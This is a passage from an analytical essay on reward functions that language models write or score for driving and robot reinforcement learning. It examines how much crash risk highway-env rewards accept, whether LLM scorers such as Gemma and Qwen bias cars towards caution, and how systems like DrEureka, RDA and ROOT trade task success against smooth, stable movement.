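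If the crash comes halfway through the drive, the length of the drive cancels out, and the accepted risk is $2(1 - s/f)$, where $s$ and $f$ are the rewards per frame for driving slowly and fast.

| Speed gained | Human-written reward | Generated reward |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s instead of 20 | 31% | 39% |
| 30 m/s instead of 25 | 27% | 0% |
| 30 m/s instead of 20 | 53% | 0% |

The model's reward accepts somewhat more risk than the human-written one for the first 5 m/s, but none for going faster than 25 m/s. The human-written reward accepts a risk of up to 53% for driving at full speed. Which reward accepts more risk therefore depends on the speeds being compared, and both accept far more than any passenger would. The model may well have picked up this tolerance for risk from human-written rewards. One revised reward isn't enough to show whether the model tends to produce the 8-point gap in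 the first row.

Both rewards would also fail Knox and colleagues' parking test. For one motorway paper in their survey, where stopping would have been dangerous, they replaced parking with never setting out, which scores zero. Neither highway reward ever goes below zero, so a car that drives for 20 seconds and crashes scores higher than one that never sets out.

The rescaling step matters because shifting rewards, unlike scaling them, can change the best policy when drives differ in length, and a crash makes a drive shorter. Adding 1 point per frame gives 40 points to a full drive but only 20 to one that ends halfway. According to the simulator's documentation, neither scaling nor shifting changes the best policy. Yet the documentation also forbids negative rewards, because a car that expects to keep losing points may crash to end the drive.

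Before rescaling, 40 safe frames earn 20 points at 30 m/s and 4 points at 20 m/s. Twenty frames at 30 m/s followed by a crash earn 10 − 1 = 9 points. The original weights therefore favour a certain crash at 30 m/s over a safe drive at 20 m/s, and the rescaling lowers the accepted crash risk to 53%. The human developers made the rescaling a default and present it as a convention that also helps training, without mentioning that it does more for safety than the collision weight does.

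### Do lenient penalties help a car learn?

A practical argument for a small crash penalty is that an untrained policy crashes constantly. If each crash subtracts hundreds of points, staying still can score higher than driving, so the policy may learn not to move and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen.

Knox and colleagues reply that a team can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or set the crash weight low at first and raise it to its proper value during training, so that by the end the policy is learning from the intended reward. They also point out that no fixed weight suits the whole of training. The penalty has to discourage crashes without making the car stay still, and a weight that does this for a beginner becomes too lenient as the driving improves. It seems right to me that the difficulty of early training is a reason to change the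 weight over time but doesn't justify a low weight in the final reward. However, they didn't test the approach, and they list an experimental demonstration as future work.

The needs of training can end up determining the penalty for a collision, as they did in a robot-arm experiment from November 2026. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, an arm has to reach a target without hitting pillars. When a collision ended the attempt, preliminary policies trained without an added safety term collapsed to a 100% collision rate. The researchers therefore let the arm pass through the pillars with a penalty of 0.2 points per step. That made the policies trainable enough to compare, but the 0.2 doesn't reflect anyone's view of how bad a collision is.

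The arm also failed in the opposite way to a car that refuses to move, possibly because it loses points at every step for its distance from the target, so a collision that ends the attempt also ends the losses. Highway-env bans negative rewards to prevent this problem. Ending an episode after a crash deters crashes when the remaining steps would earn points, but can encourage them when those steps would lose points.

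Another approach is to train one policy on a range of weights. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) draws a crash weight between 0 and 1 for each simulated driver and gives it to the policy as an input. This is meant to fill the simulation with varied drivers, but it should also let someone choose a stricter setting after training. The range still limits how strict that setting can be. At the maximum weight, a car that hits another vehicle at 10 m/s loses 2 points, the same as for missing eight waypoints, and also loses any reward it would have received afterwards.

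### Timing, discounting and training

The 39% depends on when the crash happens. The generated reward accepts a 20% risk of crashing if the crash comes as soon as the car sets out, and a 79% risk if it comes three-quarters of the way through. Even a guaranteed crash after 33 frames scores 33 points, more than the safe slow drive. An auditor should try several crash times and, if a measured crash rate for slow driving is available, use it instead of assuming that slow driving is perfectly safe.

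Discounting can change the answer. Most learning algorithms multiply a reward by a factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, for each step of delay. Knox and colleagues leave this out because they treat it as an aid to training rather than part of the task. Han and colleagues used highway-env's own training setup and trained for 20,000 steps. The example script in the Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* guide trains for the same number of steps and sets $\gamma$ to 0.8. If Han and colleagues kept that discount, the totals at the start of the drive are 5.00 for driving fast and safely, 4.94 for driving fast and crashing after 20 frames, and 4.02 for driving slowly. A certain crash 20 seconds away lowers the total by only 0.06, so driving fast still scores well above driving slowly. Slowing down scores better only once the crash is seven seconds away or less, which may be too late to avoid it.

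The same discount reduces the penalty of 765 to about 9 points when it is 20 seconds away, which raises the accepted risk from 1% to 11%. A team that calculates a penalty without discounting should repeat the calculation with the discount used in training.

An accepted risk of 39% doesn't mean that the car will crash in 39% of drives. Driving fast without crashing earns the highest total, and a policy that learns to do this gains nothing by risking a crash. A poorly trained policy may crash far more often than its reward would justify, or drive slowly because it never learned to overtake. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares several driving systems after setting the crash penalty to zero, and their rates of extreme collisions still differ. Their other reward terms and their training also differ, so the crash penalty alone couldn't have predicted which would be safest.

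The test also covers only one gamble at a time. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, check a reward more broadly by using it to rank 500 recorded runs and comparing the order with a target reward's. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In a traffic task, they gave Gemini 3 a detailed description of the target, including its tradeoffs. The model's rewards reached a correlation of 1.00 when the target counted only average speed, but 0.17 when it balanced speed against safe distances.

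Two rewards can rank drives in the same order and still accept different amounts of risk. Suppose one reward gives the crash, slow and fast drives totals of 20, 32.1 and 40, while another gives them 0, 32.1 and 40. The first accepts a crash risk of up to 39% in exchange for the faster drive, and the second accepts only up to 20%.

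## Driving: testing whether the model prefers caution to speed

A reward scorer provides no formula from which to calculate an indifference point, so researchers have mostly inferred its preferences from how cars trained on its scores drive. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, trained simulated cars on scores from two small language models. They concluded that such models have a systematic bias towards caution, even when the prompt asks for speed. The results for only one of the two models fit that conclusion, and that model's preferences may not be the cause.

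### The experiment

The car drives in highway-env, the simulator from the previous two sections. At each decision it receives its own speed and the time to collision in the left, current and right lanes. Time to collision is the number of seconds until the car would hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. The car then changes lane left or right, speeds up, slows down or does nothing. DQN, a standard learning algorithm, estimates which action leads to the highest total reward.

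Anvar and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the baseline, the car learned from the simulator's reward alone. In the second, the language model drove the car. Only the third, a hybrid, used the model as a reward scorer. The model scored each action during training, and the finished policy then drove without it.

The two models were Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, which are small enough to run on a single graphics card. The scoring prompt contains the car's speed and the time to collision in its current lane, before and after an action, and asks for a score from 0 to 10. Dividing by 10 gives a number $s$ between 0 and 1. The simulator's reward $R$ also runs from 0 to 1, and the study combined the two in three ways:

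- *dense*: $R + s$
- *averaged*: $0.5R + 0.5s$
- *centred*: $R + s - 0.5$, then rescaled to run from 0 to 1

All the cars trained in highway-fast, which highway-env defines as a lighter version of the road with three lanes, 20 other vehicles and 30-second drives. Training lasted 20,000 or 50,000 steps. Each car then did 100 test drives on highway-fast, 100 on the full highway and 100 on a merging road. A drive succeeds if the car doesn't collide. The speed score converts average speed to a scale on which 20 m/s is 0 and 30 m/s is 1. These are the results on the full highway after 50,000 steps:

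| Training signal | Success | Speed score | Lane changes per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator reward only | 89% | 0.68 | 4.5 |
| Gemma, dense | 95% | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, averaged | 99% | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Gemma, centred | 97% | 0.22 | 0.7 |
| Qwen, dense | 91% | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| Qwen, averaged | 57% | 0.78 | 7.8 |
| Qwen, centred | 80% | 0.70 | 8.2 |

The Gemma cars drove at about 22 m/s, more than 4 m/s slower than the baseline, and crashed less. Two of the three Qwen cars drove slightly faster than the baseline and crashed more, which contradicts Anvar and colleagues' claim that every approach involving a language model showed some conservative bias. Anvar and colleagues also treat the three schemes as different ways of balancing the model's judgement against the simulator's, with the dense scheme the most cautious.

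### Three schemes, one objective

The three schemes are probably the same objective. Since $R$ and $s$ each run from 0 to 1, $R + s - 0.5$ runs from −0.5 to 1.5. The paper describes the rescaling only as an affine transformation, which means a shift and a stretch. The obvious choice is to add 0.5 and divide by 2:

$$\frac{(R + s - 0.5) + 0.5}{2} = \frac{R+s}{2}$$

The result is the averaged reward. Centring subtracts 0.5 and the rescaling puts it back. The dense reward is exactly twice as large, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which of two policies earns more. If the study used this rescaling, all three schemes favour the same driving, and the differences between them come from training rather than from values. (A different rescaling could leave a small shift behind, which would matter because crashes shorten drives.)

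Such differences can arise in training because doubling the reward changes the size of the learning updates, which may help or hurt. Runs with identical settings can also produce different policies, because they start from different random numbers and try different actions. The averaged and centred schemes differ only in this second way, since their rewards are identical. With Qwen as the scorer, their success rates on the highway were 57% and 80% after 50,000 steps, and 73% and 96% after 20,000. With 100 test drives per car, testing adds a standard error of five or six points to each comparison, so most of each 23-point gap comes from the training runs.

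It makes more sense to treat the three schemes as three attempts at the same task. After 50,000 steps, Gemma's attempts had highway speed scores of 0.22 to 0.26, compared with 0.68 for the baseline. After 20,000 steps, they scored 0.23, 0.35 and 0.48, compared with 0.83. All six scores were below the baseline at the same number of steps, so Gemma is still cautious by this measure.

Qwen's speed scores after 50,000 steps average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so they could easily have come from the same distribution as the baseline's 0.68. All three were slower than the baseline after 20,000 steps, but two had caught up by 50,000. Qwen's results don't require the explanation that Anvar and colleagues give for the averaged results, which is that the two models have different risk preferences and equal weighting reveals them.

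The evidence about Gemma is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports 36 hybrid results, but they come from at most 12 trained cars, because each car drove on all three roads. The baseline used one fixed random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so we don't know how much its score varies between runs. If it varies as much as the scores of Qwen's cars did, another run might easily have scored 0.45. That would still be well above Gemma's scores at 50,000 steps, but the gap would be half as large.

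The baseline, which used no language model, also became more cautious with longer training. Its success rate on the highway rose from 63% to 89% between 20,000 and 50,000 steps, while its speed score fell from 0.83 to 0.68. A scorer that only helped the car learn faster could therefore look like one that favours caution.

### What a constant score does

Suppose the scorer returned 5 out of 10 for every action. The scores wouldn't distinguish fast actions from safe ones, but they would still change the objective. Adding the same positive score to every step rewards survival, because a car that crashes stops receiving it.

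Under its usual weights, the simulator's reward accepts a crash risk of up to 53% for driving at 30 m/s instead of 20, if the crash comes halfway. With 0.5 added to the 0.733 and 1 that a second earns at those speeds, the limit falls to

$$2\left(1 - \frac{0.733 + 0.5}{1 + 0.5}\right) \approx 36\%$$

A constant 8 out of 10 lowers the accepted risk further, to 30%. With the study's discount factor of 0.98 and the 30-second drives used in training, the accepted risks of 53% and 36% rise to 63% and 42%. Halving the total, as the averaged scheme does, makes no difference. Centring the score without adding the 0.5 back would have removed the bonus and left the accepted risk at 53%.

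The test results on highway-fast, where the cars trained, allow a rough check of whether a survival bonus could explain Gemma's slow cars. The table below compares the baseline at 50,000 steps with the average of the three Gemma cars, assuming that all the cars stay in the right-hand lane and that any crash happens halfway.

| | Baseline | Gemma cars |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 79% | 94% |
| Speed score | 0.64 | 0.21 |
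| Average seconds driven | 26.9 | 29.2 |
| Total simulator reward | 24.3 | 23.0 |
| Total with a constant 0.5 added | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| Total with a constant 0.8 added | 45.8 | 46.3 |

The baseline's faster driving earns more than the slower driving on the simulator's reward alone. Adding a constant 0.5 per second almost eliminates the difference, and the slower driving earns more once the constant exceeds about 0.55, or about 0.8 with discounting. If Gemma rated nearly all ordinary driving 9 out of 10, its scores could favour these slow policies without rating slow driving above fast driving.

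The paper doesn't report the average score from either model, so the size of the bonus is unknown. If Qwen's scores were lower on average, its bonus would have been smaller, which might explain why its cars didn't consistently slow down.

### Caution from the prompt and the traffic

Both prompts tell the model to be cautious, so a model that followed either would lean towards caution. The direct-driving prompt includes the instruction "safety first, then consider efficiency" and allows the model to slow down when unsure. The scoring prompt lists avoiding collisions first, then maintaining about 30 m/s "if safe", then smooth and human-like driving. Neither prompt specifies how much speed to give up for how much safety, so the size of the tradeoff can still be a silent default even though the prompts set its direction.

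The measurements in the scoring prompt also favour braking. The prompt states that a higher time to collision is safer, and braking raises that number at once. If a car is doing 30 m/s, 80 metres behind one doing 22 m/s, the time to collision is 10 seconds. If the car slows to 25 m/s over the next second, the figure rises to about 25 seconds. By the prompt's measure, slowing by 5 m/s has made the car much safer. The prompt also leaves out the other lanes, so the scorer has no basis for judging whether overtaking would have been better than braking.

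When the models drove the car themselves, their speed scores on the two highway roads ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 and they almost never changed lane. Some of this looks more like error than caution. In one example, the car was doing 22 m/s and was one second from a collision in its own lane and four seconds from one in the lane to its right. Under the prompt's rules it should have changed lane, but both models braked. On the merging road, Qwen had a speed score of 0.56 and avoided a collision in only 31% of drives. Anvar and colleagues accept that the models may have been unable to reason about time to collision, rather than unwilling to go fast.

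The simulator makes slow driving safer than it would be on a busy road. Anvar and colleagues point out that faster vehicles pull away from a slow car, leaving little traffic nearby for it to hit. Measuring crashes per kilometre doesn't correct for this difference in traffic. If crashes happen halfway through a run, the baseline crashed about once every 9 km on the highway and the Gemma cars about once every 29 km, but the Gemma cars had an emptier road. Any training signal that heavily rewards survival can therefore lead the policy towards slow driving.

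An experiment in the same simulator suggests that a car can learn to drive slowly without feedback from a language model. *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Nazir and Banerjee, 2025) trained one car with feedback from the language model Mistral 7B and another with hand-written rules that stood in for human feedback. Both cars completed all 40 steps and earned the same average return, 28.472. If this is the simulator's own reward under its default weights, neither car can have averaged more than about 22 m/s, because the return works out to 0.712 per step and even the slowest safe driving earns 0.667. The two cars' returns also matched to three decimal places in two harder traffic scenarios. After a short training run of 10,000 steps, the two kinds of feedback had probably either led to the same policy or had little influence on it.

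Nazir and Banerjee also wrote rules that rewarded aggressive driving. When the feedback from these rules reached the car through a learned model, the car still finished every drive, averaging less than 23 m/s by the same calculation. Slow driving in this simulator is therefore poor evidence that whoever provided the feedback wanted it.

### Evidence from other driving studies

Language models that write rewards don't consistently lean towards caution either. *DriveVLM-RL* retrained a range of methods in the CARLA simulator, with three seeds each. Two of the rewards came from Revolve, which has a language model write reward code and revise it over several rounds. At the end of training, cars trained with these two rewards collided in 77% and 93% of drives. The paper takes this as evidence that such code can't reliably produce safe driving.

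The same cars do much better when collisions are counted by distance. The car that collided in 93% of drives had 0.81 collisions per kilometre, the lowest rate of any method tested. A drive lasted until the car crashed, got stuck, left its lane or had covered 3,000 metres, so a car that kept moving had far more chances to crash. This one drove 1,284 metres on average. A car trained with a human-designed reward, which gave −1 for a collision and nothing else, collided in only 8% of drives but covered 14 metres on average. Whether a model-written reward counts as reckless or careful can thus depend on whether collisions are counted per drive or per kilometre. The Revolve rewards were the best from a search, so they don't show what the model writes in a first draft.

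In the Gran Turismo study, searches without human feedback produced less cautious cars. Besides the ten searches with human feedback, Ma and colleagues ran ten in which a language model wrote the comments. They compared how long each final car spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the track with the highest values from five runs of Sony's own agent. All ten cars from the searches with human comments stayed within both limits, but only three of the ten from the automated searches did. This may be because the prompt asked for a car that wins races, or because a model also chose the winner of each search round, rather than because the model that wrote the rewards prefers risk.

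Models also differ when asked what a car should do. In *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Bao, Zhao and Li (2026) described everyday traffic situations to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B and offered an aggressive, a neutral and a cautious option. Across 1,500 cases of merging onto a motorway, the models chose the aggressive option 403 times and the cautious one 621 times. GPT-4o was much more cautious than the other two. But Llama always chose the cautious option when the car was following a cyclist, so how cautious a model is in one situation may not predict how cautious it is in another.

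In the merging cases, French and Chinese prompts also led to more aggressive choices than English ones, although checks of the translations found no difference in tone. Bao and colleagues kept the wording fixed within each language, so the study doesn't show how much rephrasing an English prompt would change the answers. It also covers decisions rather than rewards.

Two other studies support the idea that some models have stable attitudes to risk. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports lasting differences between conservative and proactive models, and finds that higher stakes generally made models more cautious. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) uses navigation, medical triage and investment tasks in which each model first reports how dangerous the situation is and then chooses what to do. This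 design would help with driving because it separates a model that overestimates the danger from one that is less willing to accept it. Neither study had models score or write driving rewards.

### A test that could settle it

Anvar and colleagues leave open whether larger models or different prompts would reduce the bias. Nobody appears to have published a replication with larger models, or with any model released in 2026. A convincing replication would need controls that the original study lacks.

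The most important comparison is with a *constant score*. One group of cars would train on the simulator's reward plus a constant equal to Gemma's average score. If those cars drive as slowly as the cars trained on Gemma's scores, the survival bonus is enough to explain the result. A stricter version would assign Gemma's actual scores to actions at random, which keeps their average and spread but removes any link to the driving. If the cars trained on the unshuffled scores are still slower, the difference must come from which actions the model rates highly.

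*Reworded prompts* would show whether the caution comes from the model or from the instructions. One version could put speed first, another could give both goals equal priority, and a third could leave out the note that a higher time to collision is safer. If the cars speed up when the prompt puts speed first, the original wording explains much of the caution. If they stay slow under every wording, and the constant score doesn't slow them, the model is the more likely cause.

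Every condition, including the baseline, needs several seeds. If speed scores vary between runs as much as Qwen's did, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, about six runs per condition would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as Gemma's. Detecting a gap of 0.2 would take about 25 runs per condition. These figures are rough because they rest on three Qwen runs.

Testing several models would show whether caution is common among language models or particular to Gemma. Two small models that behaved differently can't establish a general bias. A new study should also keep traffic around slow cars, for instance by adding vehicles behind them, so that slowing down doesn't empty the road.

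It would take less computation to start by querying the scorer directly. The scoring prompt has only five inputs: speed and time to collision before the action, the action itself, and the same two measurements after it. A researcher could hold the time to collision at 10 seconds, raise the speed from 20 to 30 m/s and record whether the score goes up. Repeating this at other times to collision would show how much extra time to collision is needed for the model to rate the slower option higher. A few thousand queries would cover the useful range, while a single training run of 50,000 steps involves up to 50,000 scores.

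## Robots: task success against smooth and stable movement

A robot can often finish a task sooner by straining its motors, jerking its joints or dragging a leg. On a real robot, this wears out parts and causes falls. In a simulator, it lowers the score only if the reward or selection metric penalizes it.

### How a selection metric removes smoothness terms

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) report in *DrEureka* that the search in their earlier system, Eureka, tends to favour rewards without safety terms, such as a penalty on torque (the turning force a motor applies to a joint). This happens because a simulated robot can often score higher by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally.

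This can happen even if the model usually includes such terms. Suppose 12 of 16 drafts penalize torque, and the penalty lowers a draft's selection score by one standard deviation of the random variation between drafts. If that variation follows a bell curve, one of the four drafts without the penalty will win about 67% of the time, compared with 25% if the penalty didn't affect scores. The next round starts from the winner, so later drafts may never include the penalty again.

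DrEureka's own selection metrics leave out torque, jerkiness and posture. For a four-legged robot told to run at 2 m/s, each time step earns $\exp(-(v-2)^2/0.25)$, where $v$ is the robot's forward speed. For a robot hand turning a cube, the score is the cube's rate of spin, capped at 0.25 radians per second. For a four-legged robot balancing on a yoga ball, each time step it survives earns one point.

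But a metric that ignores smoothness can still favour it. In the yoga-ball task, GPT-4's first printed draft gave smooth actions a weight of 0.1. GPT-4 raised the weight to 0.5 after reading the training statistics, and the weight in the final reward is 1.0. The metric counts only survival, and jerky movements probably make the robot fall off. The average score rose from 116 to 408 after the first revision, but GPT-4 had also changed the height term, so the smoothness weight may not have caused the rise. The search discards smoothness where it lowers the score, as it can when a robot runs for speed.

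### Adding a safety instruction

One remedy is to add safety terms by hand to a finished reward. Ma and colleagues rejected this because someone would have to define each term, and a penalty that is too large can make the robot overly cautious. They put a safety instruction in the prompt instead. For the running robot, the instruction asks for a policy that is as steady and stable as possible, with the torso level and near a height of 0.34 metres, and legs that move smoothly and stay within their joint limits. They hypothesized that this would let the model "naturally balance the weighting" of all the terms.

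They then compared the final reward from this prompt with one from a prompt that gave only the target speed. The last row below shows the selection metric calculated from the average simulated speeds, as if each robot ran at a constant speed.

| | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in simulation | 1.70 m/s | 1.83 m/s |
| Speed on the real robot | 1.21 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Selection score per step | 0.70 | 0.89 |

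Without the instruction, the simulated robot ran with its hip and three feet dragging on the ground, and the real robot fell face-first at the starting line. If both rewards had been candidates in one search, the search would have selected the one that failed on the real robot. The instruction changes which rewards the model proposes, but the search still selects on speed alone.

### What the instruction left to GPT-4

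The final running reward multiplies five terms. Let $h$ be the height of the torso in metres, $g$ a measure of its tilt, $\Delta a$ the size of the change in the robot's commands from one step to the next, and $j$ a number that is 1 if any joint is past its limit and 0 otherwise:

$$R = e^{-|v-2|}\,e^{-5|h-0.34|}\,e^{-5g}\,e^{-0.1\,\Delta a}\,(1-j)$$

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so at any one moment the first four terms trade off at fixed rates, much as they would in a weighted sum. A speed error of 0.1 m/s lowers the reward as much as a height error of 2 centimetres, a tilt of just over one degree, or a change of 1 unit in the commands. Only the joint limits can't be traded off, because passing one sets the reward for that step to zero. The 2 and the 0.34 came from the prompt. GPT-4 supplied both 5s and the 0.1, which determine how much lost speed counts the same as each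 kind of instability.

The reward written without the instruction also contains a smoothness term:

$$R = e^{-(v-2)^2/2} - 0.25\,\Delta a - 0.25\,\omega$$

Here $\omega$ is how fast the body rotates. If both formulas measure $\Delta a$ in the same way, this one penalizes jerky commands more heavily near the target speed, at 0.25 per unit instead of 0.1. It has no term for height, tilt or joint limits. So the instruction probably helped more by naming a posture than by making GPT-4 prioritize smoothness in general.

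The comparison covers one final reward per prompt, with three training runs each, so it can't show which part of the instruction mattered. It also doesn't test the hypothesis about weighting, which would require training robots on the same terms with different weights. It does show that GPT-4 balanced the terms well enough for the robots to walk. When the team also varied the simulated physics during training, the robots averaged 1.66 m/s in the real world, compared with 1.32 m/s for robots trained with a reward and physics settings that people had designed.

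A reward written by a language model can lack a term for a goal named in the prompt. The cube-turning prompt asks for a policy that is "smooth and steady", and the final reward penalizes movement of the cube and deviation of the fingers from their starting position. But it has no term for smooth finger movement, and none for torque or mechanical work, both of which the human-written reward penalizes. It also has a smaller penalty for drops, relative to the reward for spinning. Dropping the cube subtracts 5 points, as much as 20 steps of spinning at the target rate earn, while the human-written reward subtracts the equivalent of 32 steps.

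On the real hand, the DrEureka policies turned the cube 4.67 radians on average and held it for 16.3 of the 20 seconds. The human-designed policy turned it 3.24 radians and held it for the full 20. The best DrEureka policy turned the cube 9.39 radians without dropping it. The simulated physics also differed, which may explain part of these differences, and results varied a lot between trials.

The yoga-ball prompt does specify some tradeoffs. It tells GPT-4 to put safety, robustness and feasibility ahead of performance, to keep the penalty terms small, and to scale any torque term by about 0.00001. GPT-4's final reward has no torque term, so it doesn't use the only numerical weight that a person supplied.

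### When a person wrote the feedback

In a side experiment in the original Eureka study, Ma and colleagues used written human comments to teach a simulated humanoid to run. The comments described the behaviour the person wanted and what needed correcting, and GPT-4 revised the reward after each one.

Twenty people unfamiliar with the work then watched two videos in random order. One showed a humanoid trained with the reward shaped by human comments, and the other showed one trained with the best reward from the automatic search. The first humanoid ran a bit slower but had a safer, more stable gait, and a large majority preferred it. The automatic search had selected rewards on forward progress alone, so a slower gait would have scored lower even if it was more stable.

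In this case a person did ask for the change, and the viewers' preference suggests that the automatic reward gave stability too little weight for most of them. But a choice between two videos doesn't show how much speed viewers would give up for a given gain in stability. They accepted this loss for this gain, and might have accepted twice the loss or preferred something between the two videos.

### Rewards that track success and still produce jerky motion

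In a project for a Stanford course, students directly measured how roughly a simulated Fetch robot arm moved. GPT-4o wrote one reward in a single attempt and another through Eureka-style refinement. A third reward subtracted a physics penalty for large commands, abrupt changes and other signs of rough handling. The students counted an *action violation* whenever a command exceeded a set size, and a *jerk violation* whenever a command changed too much from one step to the next.

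| Task and reward | Success | Jerk violations | Action violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding, single attempt | 14% | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| Sliding, refined | 64% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Sliding, physics penalty | 62% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Pick-and-place, single attempt | 37% | 31.8% | 34.1% |
| Pick-and-place, refined | 52% | 24.4% | 15.5% |
| Pick-and-place, physics penalty | 3% | 0.1% | 59.2% |

Refinement made sliding much more successful but also jerkier. On pick-and-place, it improved both success and smoothness, so better performance doesn't have to mean rougher motion. The rise in jerk in sliding may also be weak evidence about the reward, because the arm succeeded only 14% of the time before refinement and may have been doing less.

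The physics penalty nearly eliminated jerk on pick-and-place, but the success rate collapsed. This looks more like failed training than a tradeoff between smoothness and success, because the penalty also covered large commands, and violations for those nearly quadrupled (last column). A strong command that never changes produces no jerk, so the arm may have learned to push steadily in one direction. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the arm succeeded 27% of the time.

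The students also correlated the total reward in each episode with whether the robot succeeded. For sliding, the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.87 with refinement, but jerk also rose. For pick-and-place with the physics penalty, the correlation was 0.99 because the rare successes received higher total rewards than the failures. The arm still almost always failed after training with that reward.

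A correlation like this can't detect rough motion, because it depends only on how well the reward separates successes from failures. Suppose half of 100 episodes succeed and earn 10 points each, while the rest earn nothing. The correlation is 1 however jerky the successes are. If the reward instead gives the 25 jerkiest successes only 6 points each, it becomes more sensitive to smoothness, but the correlation falls to 0.94. A search that selected on this correlation would therefore choose the reward that ignores jerk.

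The project is small and reports no variation between training runs. It also measures the commands sent to the arm, not the forces on the arm's joints or on the object. Its results are best treated as an example of how success, correlation with success, and smoothness can change independently.

### Letting a model watch the robot

Two systems from 2026 try to judge how a robot moves as well as whether it succeeds. One is RDA, the system by Lee and colleagues that stopped a humanoid from throwing its package. RDA uses GPT-5 to examine images from each trial alongside the values of the reward terms. GPT-5 scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and is instructed to check for "unnatural or unintended behavior", such as crawling where the robot should walk.

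On the package task, the robot reached full success early in the search, when its alignment score (a separate model's rating of how well the behaviour matched the instruction) was only 0.30. The score rose to 0.68 by the fifth round. A search that selected on success would have had nothing left to improve after the early rounds. On this task and another in which a robot arm plugs in a charger, adding the visual analysis raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Judging how a robot moves can therefore help it succeed, although RDA had slightly lower success than Eureka across the four humanoid tasks.

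The alignment scores come from GPT-4.1, which rated videos from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues report dividing the ratings by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, yet they give the human-designed package reward a score of 0.08. The scale is therefore uncertain, though the systems can still be compared if all the scores were converted the same way.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) chooses the final policy using written descriptions of how well each candidate matched the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the rewards, and Gemini 3.1 Pro describes what is wrong in videos of the trained robots. The system keeps every reward, video critique and set of measurements in a tree, so it can return to an earlier design if a revision makes things worse. For two of the gaits, the prompt requires reward terms for orientation, body height and foot timing, among others, but Claude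 sets their weights.

A separate panel of three models then rated posture and limb coordination from 1 to 5. Across seven tasks, ROOT averaged 4.14 and the best competing method averaged 3.56. On three of the tasks, removing the stored history lowered the rating from 3.98 to 2.80, and removing the visual feedback as well lowered it to 1.84.

The team also ran ROOT's trotting policy on a real four-legged robot, where it moved with less joint jerk than the manufacturer's controller. This measurement is better evidence of smoothness than a model's rating, but the robot also took fewer steps per second. If a joint swings through the same angle, its jerk is proportional to the cube of the frequency, so stepping 10% less often would by itself reduce jerk by 27%. A fair comparison would match the speed and step rate of the two controllers.

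### What the judge decides instead

A vision-language judge can catch faults that a success score misses, and would probably have flagged the robot dragging three of its feet. But these systems still need a way to choose how much success to give up for better movement, and they leave much of that choice to the judge. ROOT's panel gives posture and coordination equal weight. RDA's judge has to decide what counts as unnatural, and whether a clumsy but successful push deserves 0.5 or 1. The instructions don't specify how much slower a robot may go to look more natural.

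The panel's ratings also differ from direct measurements. *Language to Rewards*, in which the model only sets parameters, was the competing method that averaged 3.56, but its robots scored 9.8%, 13.7% and 1.4% on measures of whether they performed the three requested four-legged gaits. Another method, LAPP, received 3.94 out of 5 for a trot that scored 0% on a measure combining survival, speed, foot timing and smoothness. Sadikoglu and colleagues accept that ratings alone can't establish correct coordination, and they report them alongside measurements and human preferences.

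People favored ROOT less strongly than the panel did. On the three tasks with human ratings, the panel gave ROOT an average of 3.98 and the competing methods about 2.9, but people preferred ROOT's videos in only 51–63% of comparisons, excluding ties. A preference rate and a rating gap are different measures, but 51% is close to an even split. The panel may be rewarding features of movement that matter less to people.

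A judge working from images can miss some rough movement. RDA gives its judge, GPT-5, 20 images at a time. A humanoid episode can last 500 steps, so the images may be about 25 steps apart, and a joint that shakes back and forth between them can look still. Torque is even harder to see, because a motor near its limit can look the same as one working gently. The judge also receives the values of the reward terms, but these help only if the reward measures the right thing. GPT-5's printed first draft of the reward for the package task has no term for joint torque or abrupt changes in the commands. If the reward writer leaves out torque, the judge may have no way to notice that it is missing.

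The same draft also contains the opposite tradeoff, favouring stability over success. Delivering the package earns a bonus of 8 points and ends the episode. A robot that stands upright just short of the goal and keeps the box still earns about 0.39 points per step. With the discount factor of 0.98 used in training, continuing to do this is worth about 0.39/(1 − 0.98), or 19 points, so holding the box there scores higher than delivering it. The prompt specified a large one-time reward for success, and 8 looks large beside the other weights, none of which exceeds 0.15.

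In the paper's sample trial, the box stopped close to the goal, but the episode continued without success. GPT-5 gave the final subtask half credit, citing imprecise placement. The next revision focused on keeping both hands on the box. The logged terms don't exactly match the printed draft, so the trial may come from another version.

Researchers could measure how a judge trades speed against stability with the paired comparisons already suggested for reward scorers, using videos in which one robot delivers the box sooner and the other sways less. They could also give the judge torque and jerk measurements for every candidate, whether or not the reward includes them, and check whether its choices change. Neither RDA nor ROOT reports such a test, so it is still unknown how much speed or success their judges would give up for smoother movement.

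## Allocating scarce help: who gains and who loses

A single passenger or robot owner might trade speed, safety and smoothness against each other. But when a reward function determines who gets help, some people benefit at others' expense, and those who lose usually had no part in writing the prompt.

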